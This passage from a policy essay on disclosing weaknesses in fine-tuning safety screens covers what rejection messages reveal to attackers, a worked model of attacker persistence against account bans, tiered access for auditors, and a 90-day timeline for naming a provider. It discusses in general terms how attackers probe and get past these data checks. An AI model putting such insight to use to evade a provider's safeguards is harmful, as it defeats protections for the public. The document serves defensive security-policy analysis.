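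Hiding a defence helps only if the attacker might guess wrong. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to compare revealing whether a model is defended with keeping it secret. Revealing it helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. Secrecy helped because the defender sometimes used an undefended model, which a fine-tuning provider has little reason to do. The study also tested image classifiers, so its figures don't carry over to fine-tuning.

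An attacker can learn more from rejection messages than from the documentation. OpenAI and Microsoft both name the categories that caused a failure, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails its data check, which makes repeated attempts cheaper. Both practices help honest customers. A provider can keep them and limit misuse by sending an account for human review after several rejections.

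That limit may matter more than keeping details secret. Suppose each attempt gets past the checks with probability s, and each failure leads the provider to shut the attacker out for good with probability q. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

P = s ÷ [s + q(1 − s)]

Suppose publishing more detail raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 5% to 10% (these figures are invented). If the provider never closes accounts, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds either way, but needs an average of 10 attempts instead of 20. At $50 a job, roughly what Murphy and colleagues paid, the average cost falls from $1,000 to $500. If the provider shuts out half of the attackers who fail after each attempt, an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 10% without the published detail and 18% with it.

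In this example, publishing the details nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, which is a real drawback. But even after publication, closing accounts lowers that chance from certainty to less than one in five. The calculation is too optimistic if banned attackers can easily open new accounts, so the result also depends on how well the provider vets customers.

### Whether anyone can fix the weakness

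Disclosure can also help defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers and defenders. Publication makes sense if it helps defenders much more, as open-source software developers generally expect, and secrecy makes sense if disclosure would help attackers much more, as armies generally expect. If disclosure would help both a great deal, it may be best to share the information only with selected people.

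Shevlane and Dafoe add that who benefits from publication depends partly on whether attackers would have found the information anyway and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. The answer also depends on whether defenders have a good fix and how easily they can put it into use.

Some researchers tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice.

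Hosted fine-tuning resembles software in that the provider can change its screening centrally, and the new version will apply to every later job. But some weaknesses may have no complete fix. Davies and colleagues argue this about checks that judge one example at a time. A provider also can't recall a harmful model that someone has already downloaded. The case for publishing a weakness is therefore much stronger if the provider can repair it.

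### Evidence from attacks and repairs

A search found no public case of someone using a provider's published description of its fine-tuning checks to defeat them. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because a successful attacker has little reason to explain what helped.

Two customers, Cohen and a poster on OpenAI's forum, couldn't predict their rejections by checking their files with OpenAI's public moderation tools. Their complaints are only weak evidence of what attackers could learn, since neither customer was trying to evade a screen, and a determined attacker might have learned more.

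The evidence on whether providers fix published weaknesses is mixed. OpenAI blocked Zhan and colleagues' dataset within about a month of their paper, but at least part of the weakness that Halawi and colleagues reported remained months later.

There is better evidence for sharing details with selected testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), access to the company's systems at various stages of development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers also received non-public configurations and classifier data, and that their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences. This work concerned Anthropic's own models, not customers' fine-tuning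 jobs, but it shows that a company can get useful criticism of a safeguard without publishing the details.

### Three tiers of disclosure

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, but sharing filter thresholds and attack-testing prompts only with trusted people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if others have already demonstrated those risks.

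For fine-tuning, the public tier should include:

- whether each check exists and which kinds of job it covers;
- the categories of harm;
- the overall catch rate, the kinds of test file behind it and the share of harmless files rejected;
- what happens after a failure, and how to appeal.

Vetted auditors would also get the thresholds and the results for each type of attack. They could then judge, for instance, whether a screen with a 90% catch rate still misses almost all files of one type. Regulators could inspect the classifier and test prompts, preferably on the provider's machines so that no copies leave.

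Charnock and colleagues list ways to reduce leaks, including using temporary accounts that close automatically, recording every file an auditor opens, and giving each person access only to what they need. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another.

The arrangement would take staff time on both sides. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, although outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got only a week. Two auditors working for 20 days at an assumed $1,000 a day each would cost $40,000, which is a small expense for Microsoft but could be a large one for a new host.

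Swire's 2001 paper contains a good objection to tiers. He concludes that security clearances and classified information generally don't suit civilian computer security. A flaw in popular software may require thousands or millions of people to install a fix, and a secret shared that widely soon leaks. This is less of a problem for hosted fine-tuning, because only the provider has to install the fix. But Swire also argues that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society, so a regulator shouldn't be the only outsider who decides what the public may know.

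It is unclear who would run the auditors' tier. The EU's AI Office already receives safety reports on the most advanced models, but it has little authority over a company that only hosts other developers' models. The AI Security Institute has the skills, but companies give it access voluntarily. eWeek reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, though the two had cooperated before.

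An independent body that all participating hosts pay for would be a better choice for most providers. It could charge each host according to its revenue and assign the auditors, so that a host couldn't pick a lenient one. Its confidentiality agreements would need to protect thresholds and prompts while guaranteeing the auditors' right to publish their overall findings. It should also publish a list of the companies that refused access.

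### When an auditor should name a provider

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, points out that transparency helps well-meaning people find safer models and helps offenders find vulnerable ones. An auditor who finds that a provider accepts harmful data faces the same problem, because naming the provider could help both groups.

Naming a provider that accepts openly prohibited training files helps attackers little, since they could learn the same thing by running one cheap fine-tuning job. The name is much more useful to buyers. But publishing the files themselves would save attackers the work of writing them and could help a provider prepare for the next audit.

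*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws brought attacks earlier but didn't change their total volume. This suggests that delaying publication is most useful if the provider uses the time to fix the weakness.

The 30 days that the audit gives providers to reply may be too short to fix a weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe note that software developers can often write a fix within weeks, but a new screen also needs testing on harmless files so that it doesn't reject too many customers. Ninety days is a reasonable default and is close to the notice that Halawi and colleagues gave OpenAI.

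| Time | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| As soon as the result is confirmed | Gives the provider the files, job numbers and outcomes in private |
| By day 30 | Asks for corrections and a date for any repair |
| Before day 90 | Repeats some jobs, with permission, if the provider reports a repair |
| Day 90 | Publishes the provider's name, the general topics, the acceptance rate and any repair |
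| After publication | Shares the files only with vetted researchers and providers |

The auditor could allow one 30-day extension if the provider shows that a repair is under way. Without a firm limit, a provider could keep the finding secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. If good evidence shows that people are already exploiting the gap, the auditor should warn the public sooner but leave out anything that would help others do the same.

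If a provider replies that it has no screen and doesn't plan to add one, waiting the full 90 days would protect nobody, so the auditor can publish once the 30-day correction period ends. If the finding is instead a subtle weakness, the auditor should describe it only in general terms, particularly if no fix exists.

In a comparative audit, several providers may have the same gap. The auditor should notify them together and publish all the results on one date, even if some finish their repairs early. Publishing one provider's result first could lead attackers to try the same attack on the others, and if the list of audited companies is already public, readers could guess which ones were still vulnerable.

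A service's closing date can also affect whether publishing helps attackers. If an auditor notified OpenAI of a weakness on 1 November 2026, the 90 days would end on 30 January 2027, more than three weeks after OpenAI plans to stop accepting fine-tuning jobs. By then, attackers could no longer use the finding on OpenAI's service. But Microsoft would still be tuning OpenAI models, so before publishing, the auditor should check, with Microsoft's permission, whether Azure has the same weakness.
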